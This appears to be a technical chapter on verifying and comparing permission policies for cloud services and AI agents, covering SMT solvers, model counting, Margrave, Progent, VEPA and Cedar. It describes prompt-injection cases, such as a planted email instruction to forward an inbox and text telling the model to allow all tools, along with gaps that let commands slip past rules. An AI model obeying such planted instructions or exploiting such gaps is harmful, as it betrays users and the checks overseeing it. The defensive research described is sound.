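Model counting can measure how much a policy allows, which a solver's yes or no does not show. It counts the solutions to a formula instead of finding a single one. Quacky, a tool built by Eiers and colleagues, translates a policy into a formula and passes it to a model counter called ABC. Text can be arbitrarily long, so the user must set a maximum length to get a finite count. The tool's page, *Quacky*, lists support for policies from AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

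In December 2021, Amazon changed a policy for its support systems and accidentally let them use `GetObject`, an action that reads stored files. A bot published the change, users raised concerns and Amazon removed the action. Eiers and colleagues counted what simplified copies of the three versions allowed, with resource names of up to 100 characters:

| Version | Actions | Requests |
|---|---|---|
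| original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| with `GetObject` | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Removing `GetObject` reduced the number of requests by about a fifth. Removing another action, `DescribeJob`, would have left it at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵, so the count distinguishes between the two actions. But it is a poor measure of risk. The corrected version still allows about 4 × 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original, mainly because the number of possible names grows quickly with their length.

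The git example has the same problem. Suppose commands can be up to 20 characters long and use the 95 printable ASCII characters. R1 allows about 95¹⁶ of them, since 16 characters can follow `git `. Commands that start with `git push ` have only 11 free characters, so R2 removes about one in 95⁵, or one in 7.7 billion. By this measure R2 hardly matters, although it stops the agent from publishing code.

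Counts are more useful when the correct number is small. Another forum policy should have let only certain users read a folder, but a wildcard let in 8.39 × 10¹⁰ possible user names of up to 20 characters. Without the wildcard, the count was 2.

Amazon also needed to count network addresses, but D'Antoni and colleagues found that ABC could not handle the formulas that Zelkova produces, so they group addresses that the policy treats alike. For each group, an ordinary SMT solver checks whether the policy allows some request from one address in the group. The count is the total size of the groups for which it does. In their example, three groups contain 2²⁴, 2²⁵ and 2²⁴ addresses, and the policy allows requests from the last two, which together contain about 50 million addresses.

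Vatsa and colleagues use counting to check descriptions of policies. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, first computes an exact regular expression for the resources a policy allows, which can run to thousands of characters. A language model then writes a shorter one. The tool compares the two by

J = (texts that both match) / (texts that at least one matches)

and keeps the short version only if J reaches a threshold that the user sets. Of 546 AWS policies, 497 received a short version with a score of 1, and 27 received one with a score of 0. The tool rejects the second kind and shows the exact expression instead.

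This check is necessary because language models can misjudge what a policy does. Vatsa and colleagues gave reasoning models such as Grok 3, now more than a year old, 20 requests for each policy, half of which the policy allowed. The models predicted 59.1 to 67.9 percent of the decisions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A description of a policy can also score high and still be unsafe. Under deny-overrides, the example policy allows all git commands except pushes. The shorter description "all git commands" would score above 0.999999999, so only a threshold of exactly 1 would reliably reject it.

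### What a proof depends on

A solver's proof applies to the agent only if the formula describes the agent's policy correctly. Suppose the translation assumes that `git push *` covers a bare `git push`, but in the agent it does not. The solver will then prove that R2 blocks every push, even though the agent runs `git push` under R1. An incomplete translation can also cause false alarms. For example, a solver may return the nonexistent AWS action `s3:FooBar` as a counterexample unless the formula lists the real actions. Quacky includes such a list.

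Barnett and colleagues tested their translation against the program that makes Amazon's access decisions. They generated about 1,500 cases to cover the ways different kinds of policy can combine, and the translation gave the same answer as the program in every case. A third version, which they wrote from Amazon's public documentation, missed two unusual cases, and Amazon then corrected the documentation. Anyone who models an agent from its manual alone could make the same mistake. Codex's command for checking rule files could supply test cases for those rules, but not for Codex's other permission layers.

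The solver must also be correct. A `sat` answer is easy to check, because the user can run the counterexample through the program that enforces the policy. An `unsat` answer comes with no example to try, so a bug in the solver could produce a false proof. Some solvers can output a proof for a smaller program to check. Zelkova runs several solvers at once for speed, and takes the first answer without comparing it with the others.

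Finally, the property must match its author's intent. The query in the worked example covers only commands that start with `git push `, so it misses the bare `git push`, which lacks the final space, and `git -C . push`, which also publishes code. R1 allows `git -C . push` under deny-overrides, yet the solver still returns `unsat`. A policy that allows nothing also satisfies every prohibition, so the author should check that necessary calls such as `git status` can run. Amazon's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, uses Zelkova this way to confirm that new customers' policies give it the access it needs.

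Amazon had to revise its definition of "public". Zelkova first removed the parts of a policy that applied only to trusted accounts, networks or users, and called the policy public if anything remained. This assumed that any list of trusted values was small, but a policy can list hundreds of large address ranges that together cover the whole internet. Under the old definition, even a correct proof that a policy was "not public" could have missed this problem. After talking to customers, Amazon decided that access from more than 2²⁴ network addresses, about 16.8 million, counts as public.

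### When the answer is "unknown"

A solver can also return `unknown`, which means it neither found a solution nor proved that there is none. This can happen when the solver runs out of time or has no complete method for that kind of formula. Zelkova also returns `unknown` when a policy contains something it cannot translate.

Solvers can fail even on small formulas. Backes and colleagues used two solvers, Z3 and CVC4, to check whether any text matches the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No such text exists, because the first pattern is a stricter form of the second. Neither solver could solve the problem, although a known method solves all problems of this kind. Amazon therefore extended Z3 with a procedure for regular expressions and ran the extended solver alongside the original Z3 and CVC4.

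An `unknown` result doesn't show whether the policy is safe. A program that uses the solver to decide whether a new policy may take effect should treat `unknown` like a counterexample and either reject the policy or send it to a person. The user can also simplify the patterns, try another solver or split the question into one query per tool. Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 pairs of policies, got no answer within the time limit for 26, and left those pairs out of their results.

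## What does a change to the rules newly allow?

Change-impact analysis computes which calls two versions of a policy decide differently. Let P be the policy before an edit and P′ the policy after it. The main results are two sets:

- A(P′) ∖ A(P), the newly allowed calls, which the agent can now make without a person's approval
- A(P) ∖ A(P′), the newly blocked calls, which used to run without approval and now end in ask or deny

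An edit is an expansion if it newly allows at least one call, even if it also blocks a thousand others, and a narrowing if it newly allows none. An SMT solver can tell which by looking for a solution to F(P′) ∧ ¬F(P), meaning a call that the edited policy P′ allows and the original policy P does not. If no solution exists, the edit is a narrowing.

This analysis uses the old policy as the standard, so nobody has to write security requirements. However, it does not report calls that both versions wrongly allow.

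### Two edits to the example

Suppose the example policy runs in a deny-first agent, and its author notices that the agent refuses the push to `docs` despite R3. Deleting R2 fixes the problem. Before the edit, the policy allows every git command except pushes. Afterwards, no deny rule for the shell remains, so it allows every git command. If M(R) again stands for the calls that a rule R matches, then

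A(P′) ∖ A(P) = M(R2).

The author wanted one new command and got every push, including `git push origin main` and `git push --force`. The edit blocks nothing new.

In a last-match agent, the original file already handles both pushes correctly, because R2 blocks the push to `main` and R3 allows the push to `docs`. Now someone appends a sixth rule, allow `git *`, perhaps by pasting in a colleague's list. The new rule is the last match for every git command, so

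A(P′) ∖ A(P) = M(R2) ∖ M(R3),

which is every push except the one to `docs`. The added line is an exact copy of R1, which was in the file all along.

The effect of an edit depends on the conflict rule, as these cases show:

| Edit | Conflict rule | Newly allowed | Newly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete R2 | deny-overrides | every push | nothing |
| delete R2 | last-match | every push except to `docs` | nothing |
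| delete R2 | first-applicable | nothing | nothing |
| append allow `git *` | last-match | every push except to `docs` | nothing |
| append allow `git *` | deny-overrides | nothing | nothing |
| append deny `git push *` | last-match | nothing | the push to `docs` |
| delete R1 | deny-overrides | nothing | every git command except pushes |

### Why a text diff misleads

People usually review an edit as a text diff, a list of added and removed lines. The first three rows of the table have the same diff, one deleted line, but three different effects. Deleting a line can grant access, and adding one can remove it. The effect depends on other rules, which the diff may not show because they may be far away in the file or in a different file.

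A text diff can also suggest that permissions changed when they did not. Vatsa and colleagues gave 41 graduate students and software engineers two cloud policies that differed in their text but allowed the same requests. Only 18 correctly answered that the new version added no access, and only 16 that it removed none.

When a team switches to a different permission mode or moves its file to another agent, the default or the conflict rule can change even though the diff is empty. P includes both the default and the conflict rule, so change-impact analysis covers these cases too. For instance, switching the example from deny-overrides to first-applicable newly allows every push.

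The two sets above still leave out changes between deny and ask, such as turning R2 into an ask rule under deny-overrides. A full comparison has to record both the old and new decisions for each call. Three possible decisions give nine pairs, six of which are changes.

### How Margrave compares two policies

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, presented a tool that records such pairs. The tool, Margrave, reads policies written in a subset of XACML and represents them as decision diagrams. A decision diagram works like a flow chart that tests one yes-or-no fact at a time and ends in a decision. Margrave compares two policies in six steps:

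1. **List the facts.** Each attribute value in the policies becomes a variable, such as "the role is student" or "the action is assign". The shell rules of the example need "is a git command", "is a push" and "is the push to `docs`".
2. **Draw a diagram for each rule.** Every path tests the variables in the same order. Margrave stores identical parts of a diagram only once and drops any test that makes no difference to the outcome.
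3. **Combine the rules.** Margrave walks through two diagrams in parallel and applies the policy's combining algorithm where their paths end. It supports deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable.
4. **Exclude impossible requests.** The user can state facts about the world, such as "no faculty member is a student". Requests that contradict them get a separate outcome, "excluded".
5. **Combine the two versions.** Margrave walks through the old and the new policy's diagrams in the same way, but now each path ends in both decisions, such as "deny, then permit". There are four outcomes (permit, deny, not applicable and excluded) and so sixteen possible pairs.
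6. **Query the result.** The user picks a kind of change, such as deny to permit, and Margrave returns the requests to which it applies.

For the deletion of R2 under deny-overrides, with ask in place of "not applicable", the combined diagram looks like this:

```
is it a git command?
├─ no:  ask → ask
└─ yes: is it a push?
        ├─ no:  allow → allow
        └─ yes: deny → allow
```

The sketch leaves out impossible combinations, such as a push that is not a git command. The test for `docs` is gone because both versions of the policy treat a `docs` push like any other push. Only the last line is a change, and it covers every push.

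When the order of tests is fixed, each policy has exactly one diagram. Two policies that decide every request the same way therefore produce the same diagram, even if their text differs.

Fisler and colleagues show how listing what a change newly allows helps people who have no formal requirements. In their example, a university lets faculty assign and view grades and students receive their final grades. A developer then adds teaching assistants but gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new version permits, and four of them concern final grades. Assistants should have no say in final grades, so an attentive reader would spot the mistake. In the corrected version, the list contains only requests concerning coursework grades.

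A later edit lets relatives of faculty members take courses. All the changes concern receiving grades, as intended, but some involve people who are themselves on the faculty, so a professor married to another professor could both assign and receive final grades. Margrave only lists this case, and the reader still has to recognise the problem.

The user can also check a property of the change alone, for example that no difference between the versions involves final grades. The change may satisfy such a property even if the whole policy violates it. For an agent, a team could require that an edit allow no new pushes, even if the old policy already allows some.

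The researchers tried Margrave on the policy of Continue, a conference-management web application that one of them had originally written. Testing had already uncovered errors in how Continue handled people with several roles. The policy needed 50 variables, and its diagram had 1,268 nodes, or 817 after they excluded impossible requests. They checked twelve properties and found violations. Some resulted from how they had modelled the policy, while others looked like real bugs, which they were still investigating.

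They also compared versions of the Continue policy. The combined diagram had 1,133 nodes and took two milliseconds to compute, but the paper does not report what the comparison revealed. The case study therefore shows that the method can handle a working system's policy, but the evidence that it helps people find mistakes comes from the invented university example.

Margrave's true-or-false variables are a poor fit for shell patterns because, as with a SAT solver, the user must supply every relation between them.

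### Changes to firewalls

Firewall administrators face the same problem, often under time pressure. Liu describes changes as a major source of policy errors and gives an algorithm that computes the exact impact of a proposed change to a firewall policy. A later version of Margrave also handles firewalls. *The Margrave Tool for Firewall Analysis*, by Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, compares it with six other tools, at least three of which offered some form of change-impact analysis.

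The newer Margrave answers a query with scenarios, which are concrete packets that behave as the query describes. In one example, a firewall blocks all traffic from the address 10.1.1.2, and an administrator adds a rule that blocks web traffic from that address to one server. Margrave reports no difference between the old and new policies because the older rule already blocks that traffic. If the new rule names 10.1.1.3 instead, Margrave returns a web packet from 10.1.1.3 that the two policies treat differently.

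In the paper's printed list, however, the new rule comes below one that permits web traffic to that server from any address. A first-match firewall would never reach the new rule, so the reported difference appears only if the new rule is higher in the list. Even specialists can misplace a rule when writing an ordered list by hand.

In another example, a manager behind two firewalls in a row cannot browse the web, although the outer firewall has a rule that allows it. The inner firewall replaces the manager's address with its own, so the rule never matches. Allowing the inner firewall's address would fix this, but contractors and other employees share that address and could gain access too. A change-impact query can check whether a proposed fix gives new access only to the manager. An agent's permission layers can interact in the same way, for example when a hook rewrites a call before the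 rules are applied.

The tool can also find packets that get the same decision as before, but from a different rule. Suppose someone pastes a second copy of R2 directly below the first in a last-match file. No decision changes, but the copy now decides the pushes to `main`, and the original is now redundant. Anyone who later deletes one of the two needs to know that the other is still there.

### Checking a change before it takes effect

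A system can also use the comparison to block only the changes that expand access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such a check, CheckNoNewAccess, in IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for reviewing permissions. The check compares an existing policy with a proposed replacement and passes only if the replacement grants no new access. A team can run it on every proposed edit and send only the failures to a reviewer. If the example were an AWS policy, deleting R2 would fail the check, while appending a copy of R1 would pass.

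Shi and colleagues apply the same test while an agent is working. In their system, Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. The model might write bad rules, or an attacker might manipulate it through a planted instruction, so a deterministic program decides which revisions take effect.

Progent uses deny-overrides with deny as the default, so it checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches. For a tool t, let Φ(P, t) be the deny-overrides formula for the rules that concern t. A revision from P to P′ is a narrowing if, for every tool t and all values of its arguments,

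Φ(P′, t) ⇒ Φ(P, t).

Progent checks this implication with an SMT solver, one tool at a time. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. Progent checks the agent's next call against the current policy and runs it if the policy allows it.
3. The model judges whether the call could make a revision necessary. It does not see the call's result at this point, so an instruction planted in the result cannot influence the judgement.
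4. If a revision may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. If the new policy is a narrowing, it takes effect at once. If it is an expansion, it needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools, which is an expansion. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the Slack tool to that recipient, which is a narrowing. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction and proposes allowing `send_email`, the solver detects an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

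An introductory passage of the paper defines an expansion as a revision that makes the allowed set strictly larger, and a narrowing as any other revision. By that wording, a revision that replaces one permitted recipient with another would be a narrowing and take effect automatically. The formal definition and the algorithm avoid this error because they classify a revision as an expansion if it allows any call that was not allowed before.

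Between two approvals, the allowed sets can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It limits how a policy can grow, but not how broad the first policy is. If the first policy lets the agent email anyone, an attacker can steal the inbox without a revision. Automatic narrowing also carries some risk, because a planted instruction might cause the model to remove a tool that the task needs, and restoring it would require approval.

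### How well Progent stopped attacks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB (Agent Security Bench) covers ten other scenarios. Progent lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

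The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was used both to run the agent and to write the policies. That model is more than two years old, and a defence has fewer attacks to stop when the agent is better at resisting planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, also an older model now, only 6.8 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5 percent succeeded with Progent.

In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdict then made no difference, because narrowings and expansions both took effect. The reductions to 1.0 and 3.9 percent therefore come from the rules that the model wrote and from their strict enforcement, and they are no evidence for the value of the SMT check. A comparison of settings on AgentDojo gives a better idea of what the check adds:

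| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| no defence | 39.9% |
| first policy only, no revisions | 2.5% |
| all revisions take effect | 1.0% |
| narrowings take effect, Progent refuses expansions | slightly below 1.0% |
| a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it sees any untrusted data. Revisions help even when all of them take effect, probably because many restrict the policy further. Refusing expansions adds only a small gain on these attacks. In the last setting, the researchers assumed a careful user who would never, for example, let the agent send money to arbitrary recipients.

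In further tests, attacks aimed at the revision step, such as planted text telling the model to allow all tools, raised attack success rates only marginally, although Progent again approved every expansion. A proof is still useful against untested attacks, because monotonic confinement holds however the attacker manipulates the model.

Only 6 percent of the revisions on AgentDojo were expansions, the only kind that would have needed approval. Shi and colleagues conclude that a person could review them with little effort. But the percentage does not measure how many prompts a user would see per task, because revisions that change nothing also count as narrowings and increase the total number of revisions.

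### Does the top layer limit what lower layers allow?

Progent can also combine several policies. An organisation, a developer and a user may each write a generic policy, which stays fixed for all tasks and ranks above the policy that the model writes. Let G be a generic policy, P the policy for the task and (G, P) their combination. The paper claims that

A(G, P) ⊆ A(G),

so that the agent can never do more than the generic policy allows. The paper's own algorithm does not guarantee this. It applies G first and follows G's decision if one of G's rules matches. If none matches, it leaves the decision to P.

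Suppose G allows reading any file and forbids `git push origin main`, while P allows all git commands:

| Call | G alone | P alone | G above P |
|---|---|---|---|
| read `README` | allow | block by default | allow |
| `git push origin main` | forbid | allow | forbid |
| `git status` | block by default | allow | allow |

The call `git status` is a counterexample. G alone would block it, but the combination allows it because no rule in G mentions it.

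The general result follows from the algorithm. If F is the set of calls that G's forbid rules match, then

A(G, P) = A(G) ∪ (A(P) ∖ F).

The combined policy allows everything G allows and possibly more, which is the reverse of the claim. Crampton and Williams had found the same behaviour in XACML. When only one of two policies covers a call, the call gets that policy's decision.

The guarantee does hold for explicit prohibitions. No call in F can run, whatever the lower policies contain, as long as every forbid rule returns something other than the default response. This condition is needed because the algorithm treats any call that gets the default response as unmatched. A lower policy also cannot restrict what G explicitly allows. If P forbade reading `README`, the agent could still read it.

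Monotonic confinement also survives the layering. As long as G stays fixed, the formula implies that A(G, P) can only shrink when A(P) does.

Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules, so an organisation cannot set a true upper limit by adding a rule that forbids everything else. That rule would block every call. The organisation would instead have to write negated conditions for every tool, such as "forbid the shell tool unless the command is `git status`". Alternatively, Progent could use its solver to check that A(P) ∖ F ⊆ A(G) before accepting a task policy.

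### Rules that change with experience

A guardrail may also have to change over months of use, as new kinds of failure appear. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes a system that learns new rules from feedback on its earlier decisions. A language model first translates each agent action into a record with eight fields, such as the action, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. Each field has a fixed list of possible values. A rule allows or refuses all records whose fields have certain values.

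After each batch of actions, VEPA receives the correct decision for some of them. A second language model then proposes edits to the rules, and a deterministic program checks the edited policy for conflicts by comparing every allow rule with every refuse rule. If a record would match both rules in a pair, the program rejects the policy and returns that record to the model as a counterexample.

VEPA has no conflict rule because it does not accept conflicts. The example policy would fail this check. Its author would have to rewrite R1 as "git commands other than pushes" and R2 as "pushes other than the one to `docs`". After these changes and a similar one to R5, all six conflict rules discussed above would give the same decisions. The drawback is that anyone who adds an exception must also edit the rule it limits.

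The program is less strict about regressions, which are decisions that were right before an edit and wrong after it. It replays past examples that the old policy decided correctly and counts how many the new policy gets wrong. Edits that cause regressions can still take effect if they correct enough other errors. In a test that combined three collections of recorded agent behaviour, 3.8 percent of previously correct decisions became wrong. The figure was 8.5 percent for LiSA, a guardrail that keeps its lessons as written text, and 12.7 percent for RIPPER, an older method for learning rules.

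A replay covers only recorded examples, so it can't show everything an edit newly allows. The number of possible records is finite, so a change-impact analysis could in principle describe every newly allowed one.

As a further safeguard, VEPA activates a new rule only after enough examples support it. A rule with no contradicting examples needs 13 supporting examples, a rule with one needs about 32, and a rule with two needs about 51. These thresholds keep the estimated error rate at or below 5 percent. The estimate is a median, so under the system's own statistical model, a rule that barely qualifies still has about a one-in-two chance of a higher true error rate. The language model may also have derived the rule from the same examples that support it, in which case the estimate is too optimistic. Progent can require a person to approve a new permission, whereas VEPA can put an allow rule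 into effect on this evidence alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran VEPA without the checking program, and its F1 score fell by 0.13. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both wrongly allowed and wrongly refused actions. Besides checking for conflicts, the program rejects rules that are not valid in VEPA's rule language, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from losing the conflict check.

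The guarantee covers only what happens after the first language model has translated an action into a record. If the model labels confidential data as public, the rules will consistently give the wrong answer. VEPA also can't learn a rule that depends on a distinction the fixed fields don't capture.

### Describing a difference in readable form

Whoever approves an expansion needs to know what it adds, and a single counterexample may not be enough to show this. When checking the deletion of R2, a solver might return only `git push origin docs`, the one command that the author meant to allow, and omit the other commands that the deletion newly allows.

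Vatsa and colleagues therefore extended their summary tool to differences between policies. It treats the newly allowed and the newly blocked requests separately. For each set, a language model again shortens an exact regular expression for the affected resources, such as files in cloud storage, and the tool scores the result. The researchers applied it to 546 pairs, each consisting of an AWS policy and an automatically altered version of it:

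| Effect of the alteration | Pairs |
|---|---|
| only newly allowed requests | 302 |
| only newly blocked requests | 48 |
| both | 44 |
| no difference | 126 |
| no answer within the time limit | 26 |

Nearly a quarter of the changes altered a policy's text but not its decisions. The model's short descriptions were less reliable for newly allowed requests, which matter more for security. Of 340 valid descriptions of such requests, 298 matched the exact expression and 25 had almost nothing in common with it. For newly blocked requests, 88 of 91 matched and the other 3 had almost nothing in common with it. The tool's similarity score can catch these failures. The descriptions cover only resources, so a reviewer can learn that a folder has become accessible but not whether people may read or delete it.

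The 41 people who had compared two differently worded policies repeated the task with the tool's descriptions. This time 39 correctly answered that the new version added no access, up from 18, and 38 that it removed none, up from 16. Their earlier attempt without the tool may have helped, though Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone could not explain the gain. The policies were equivalent, so a solver's "no difference" result would have been enough. The study did not test whether people can recognise a dangerous expansion from a regular expression.

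The appended copy of R1 would be a harder case. Under last-match, it newly allows every push except the one to `docs`, and a regular expression that leaves out a single command is long and hard to read. "All commands that start with `git push`" is much clearer and wrong about only one command. That error is harmless for someone reviewing an expansion because it overstates the new access. A description that left out `git push origin main` would be just as close to the exact set but could hide the command that matters most. Similarity to the exact set is therefore the wrong test, but a solver can check that the short description covers every newly allowed call.

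## What is gained by a policy language designed for analysis?

An SMT solver can return `unknown` if a policy contains conditions that the solver or the translation cannot handle. AWS designed Cedar, an open-source policy language, to avoid this. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* which features they left out so that every rule that passes a type check has an exact translation into a decidable logic. A logic is decidable if some procedure can answer every question in it in a finite number of steps, although hard questions can still take too long to answer in practice.

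### How Cedar decides a tool call

A Cedar rule has an effect, permit or forbid, and can set conditions on four parts of a request:

- the principal, who makes the request
- the action
- the resource that the action affects
- the context, which holds other facts such as the time

For an agent, the principal is usually the user it works for, the action is the tool, and the context includes the tool's arguments. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. This is deny-overrides with deny as the default, so A(P) = L ∖ D.

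Suppose an agent reaches its tools through a gateway, a program that checks each call and passes it on. Instead of a shell, the gateway offers separate tools such as `git_status`, `git_push` and `read_file`. The push tool takes a remote, a branch and an optional true-or-false argument, `force`. Rules R2 and R4 of the example then look like this:

```
// R2, with R3 as an exception
forbid (
  principal,
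  action == Action::"git_push",
  resource
)
unless {
  !(context.input has force && context.input.force) &&
  context.input.remote == "origin" &&
  context.input.branch == "docs"
};

// R4
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"read_file",
  resource
)
when { context.input.path like "secrets/*" };
```

R3 becomes an exception inside R2, as deny-overrides requires. The policy also needs permit rules for the git tools and for reading files to replace R1 and R5. Cedar has no ask effect, so a team that wants one has to split its policy in two, as described earlier.

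Separate tools also close a gap in the original R2, which missed `git -C . push`. Every push now goes through `git_push`, so the spelling of the command no longer matters. The gap returns if the gateway also offers a general shell tool.

### What the designers left out

Cedar has no loops and no user-defined functions. A rule can test whether a set contains a given value, or any or all of the values in another set, but it cannot apply an arbitrary test to each element. Text patterns can use the * wildcard but not general regular expressions. Arithmetic is limited to comparison, addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant. A rule cannot read a file, call a server or change anything, so its result depends only on the request and the data that comes with it.

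Groups were harder to make decidable. Cedar lets a rule test whether a user belongs to a team, and teams can belong to other teams. Consider this condition:

`Team::"A" in Team::"B" && Team::"B" in Team::"A"`

Cedar does not allow circular membership, so teams A and B can never each belong to the other. Without this constraint, a solver could report a false counterexample in which they do. A general formula saying that no team belongs to itself would rule this out, but statements about all possible objects make the logic undecidable. Cutler and colleagues instead state the requirement only for the objects that the rules can refer to, here teams A and B. A rule can refer to only finitely many objects, so the translation needs only finitely many such statements, and they are enough to exclude the false counterexample.

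### What type checking adds

A rule can fail during evaluation, for example when it reads an argument that the call left out. Cedar ignores a rule that fails. In XACML's terms, Cedar treats a deny rule that evaluates to Indeterminate{D} as if it did not apply.

The author of R2 might shorten the first condition to `!context.input.force`. If the agent then pushes to `main` and omits `force`, R2 fails to evaluate, Cedar ignores it, and the permit rule lets the push run. Cedar's validator catches this mistake in advance by comparing each rule with a schema, which lists the actions and the types of their arguments. It rejects the shortened rule because `force` is optional and the rule does not first check that it is present.

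The validator checks a rule separately for each action. R2 mentions a branch, which `read_file` does not have. But the test for `git_push` is always false for `read_file`, so the validator can ignore the rest of the condition and avoid a false alarm about the missing branch.

Type checking rules out most failures before the analysis begins, but not all of them. For example, the validator accepts a rule that forbids transfers when `amount + fee > 500`, because its types are correct. But Cedar stores integers in 64 bits, so adding a fee of 1 to the largest possible amount overflows. The forbid rule then fails, and a general permit rule would let the transfer run. The translation represents overflow, so a solver checking whether any transfer above 500 can run would find a call like this one.

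Data about users and groups can also be missing. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) states that Cedar's analyses assume the application supplies every object that the rules and data refer to. If one is missing, a rule may fail in a way that the proof does not cover.

An outside test supports these concerns. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes tests that the security company Doyensec developed with Teleport's funding. Cedar failed a test that required overflows and missing objects to cause validation errors. The testers also predicted, without testing it, that Cedar would not enforce deny rules when runtime errors occur.

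### What AWS has proved, and what it tests

AWS maintains two versions of Cedar. The production code is in Rust, a programming language. The other version is a much shorter model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. The proofs about the model cover these parts:

| Part of the model | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Authorizer, which combines the rules | A matching forbid rule always blocks a request, and no request succeeds without a matching permit rule |
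| Selection of relevant rules | Skipping the other rules never changes a decision |
| Validator | A rule that it accepts never causes a type error on data that fits the schema |
| Symbolic compiler, which turns rules into formulas | The formula gives the same result as the rule on all well-formed data |
| Counterexample extractor | The request it returns, with its data, is well-formed and breaks the property |

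*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that kept it from ever finishing on certain inputs.

In 2024 the symbolic compiler had been proved correct only on paper. Torlak has since proved both the compiler and the extractor correct in Lean. The extractor is needed because a solver's answer describes infinitely many possible objects and may contain circular groups among objects the rules never mention. It keeps the solver's answer for the relevant objects, removes all other group memberships and builds a finite example that Cedar can evaluate.

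This took 505 hours of proof work and about 21,700 lines of proof, for a model of about 2,200 lines. Much of the work is reusable, and Torlak then needed only one working day to write and verify five analyses. Four check properties described earlier, such as whether two policies are equivalent, and the fifth checks whether two policies have no allowed request in common. The proofs still assume that the SMT solver is correct.

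The proofs also apply to the Lean model, not to the Rust code that makes the decisions. AWS compares the two by differential random testing, which gives both the same random policies, data and requests and reports any disagreement. By 2024, AWS was running each test for six hours a day, usually with millions of inputs. These tests and random tests of the Rust code alone had uncovered 21 bugs. In one, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing octal numbers, while the model rejected them.

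Random testing can miss errors that few inputs trigger. It missed a mistake, since fixed by AWS, in how the Rust code evaluated group membership. At one stage, about a third of the random conditions were just "true" or "false" and exercised little of the code, so Disselkoen and colleagues added a generator of more varied ones. AWS now also runs a Rust version of Torlak's analyses and tests it daily against the Lean version.

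People outside AWS can check the proofs. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists at least six separate proof checkers that accept them. This is good evidence that the theorems hold for the model, but it does not show that the Rust code matches the model.

### Tools for analysing a Cedar policy

AWS has open-sourced the symbolic compiler and a command-line program that uses it. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the program compares two policies and gives one of four results for each combination of user type, action and resource type: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each policy allows something the other does not). A team that wants to block changes that add permissions must therefore reject both "more permissive" and "incomparable".

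In one of AWS's examples, a shop permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The change newly allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though, as AWS points out, the longer rule looks stricter. The program reports the new policy as more permissive.

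In another example, the mistake blocks access. A photo service lets people see their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this rule into several, including one that forbids access to any image that isn't public. The forbid rule also applies to owners, who can no longer see their own private photos. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive.

The program can also look for faults in a single policy:

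- a permit rule that has no effect because another permit rule covers all its requests
- a permit rule with conditions that can never all be true
- a permit rule that forbid rules cancel completely
- an action that the policy always denies

If R3 were kept as a separate permit rule, it would have the first and third of these faults. Torlak ran a similar tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers and found unintended overlaps or redundant rules in three of them.

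### AgentCore's checks

AWS uses Cedar to control agents in Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AgentCore Gateway, which sits between an agent and its remote tools, checks each call against the policy before the call reaches the tool and blocks any call that no rule permits. It also omits from the model's tool list any tool that the policy would always deny.

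The gateway uses the tools' descriptions to build a Cedar schema that gives each argument a name and a type. Facts about the user, such as a customer's tier, come from the user's login token, which the model cannot change. The model supplies the arguments, so a rule should not rely on them to establish who the user is. The policy does not control tools that the agent reaches without the gateway, such as a shell on its own computer.

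AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists checks for three kinds of faulty rule:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| too permissive | permit a discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100 |
| too restrictive | forbid every action, with no conditions |
| impossible to satisfy | permit a refund if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum |

The first and third examples come from AWS. In the third, the author wrote "and" instead of "or". These checks run while someone writes a policy, including when a language model drafts the rules from an English description. When an administrator attaches the policy to a gateway, AgentCore analyses all the rules together, so it would find the earlier pair of refund rules, in which the forbid rule cancels the permit rule. If it finds an error like this, it does not attach the policy and explains the problem.

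The checks look for rules that are probably wrong, without a statement of what the author intended. If someone permits refunds up to $5,000 instead of $500, the rule passes because it is neither always true nor impossible. Conversely, R5 would look too permissive on its own because it permits every read, even though R4 restricts it as intended. To catch the wrong refund limit, the author has to state the intended limit separately and check the policy against it.

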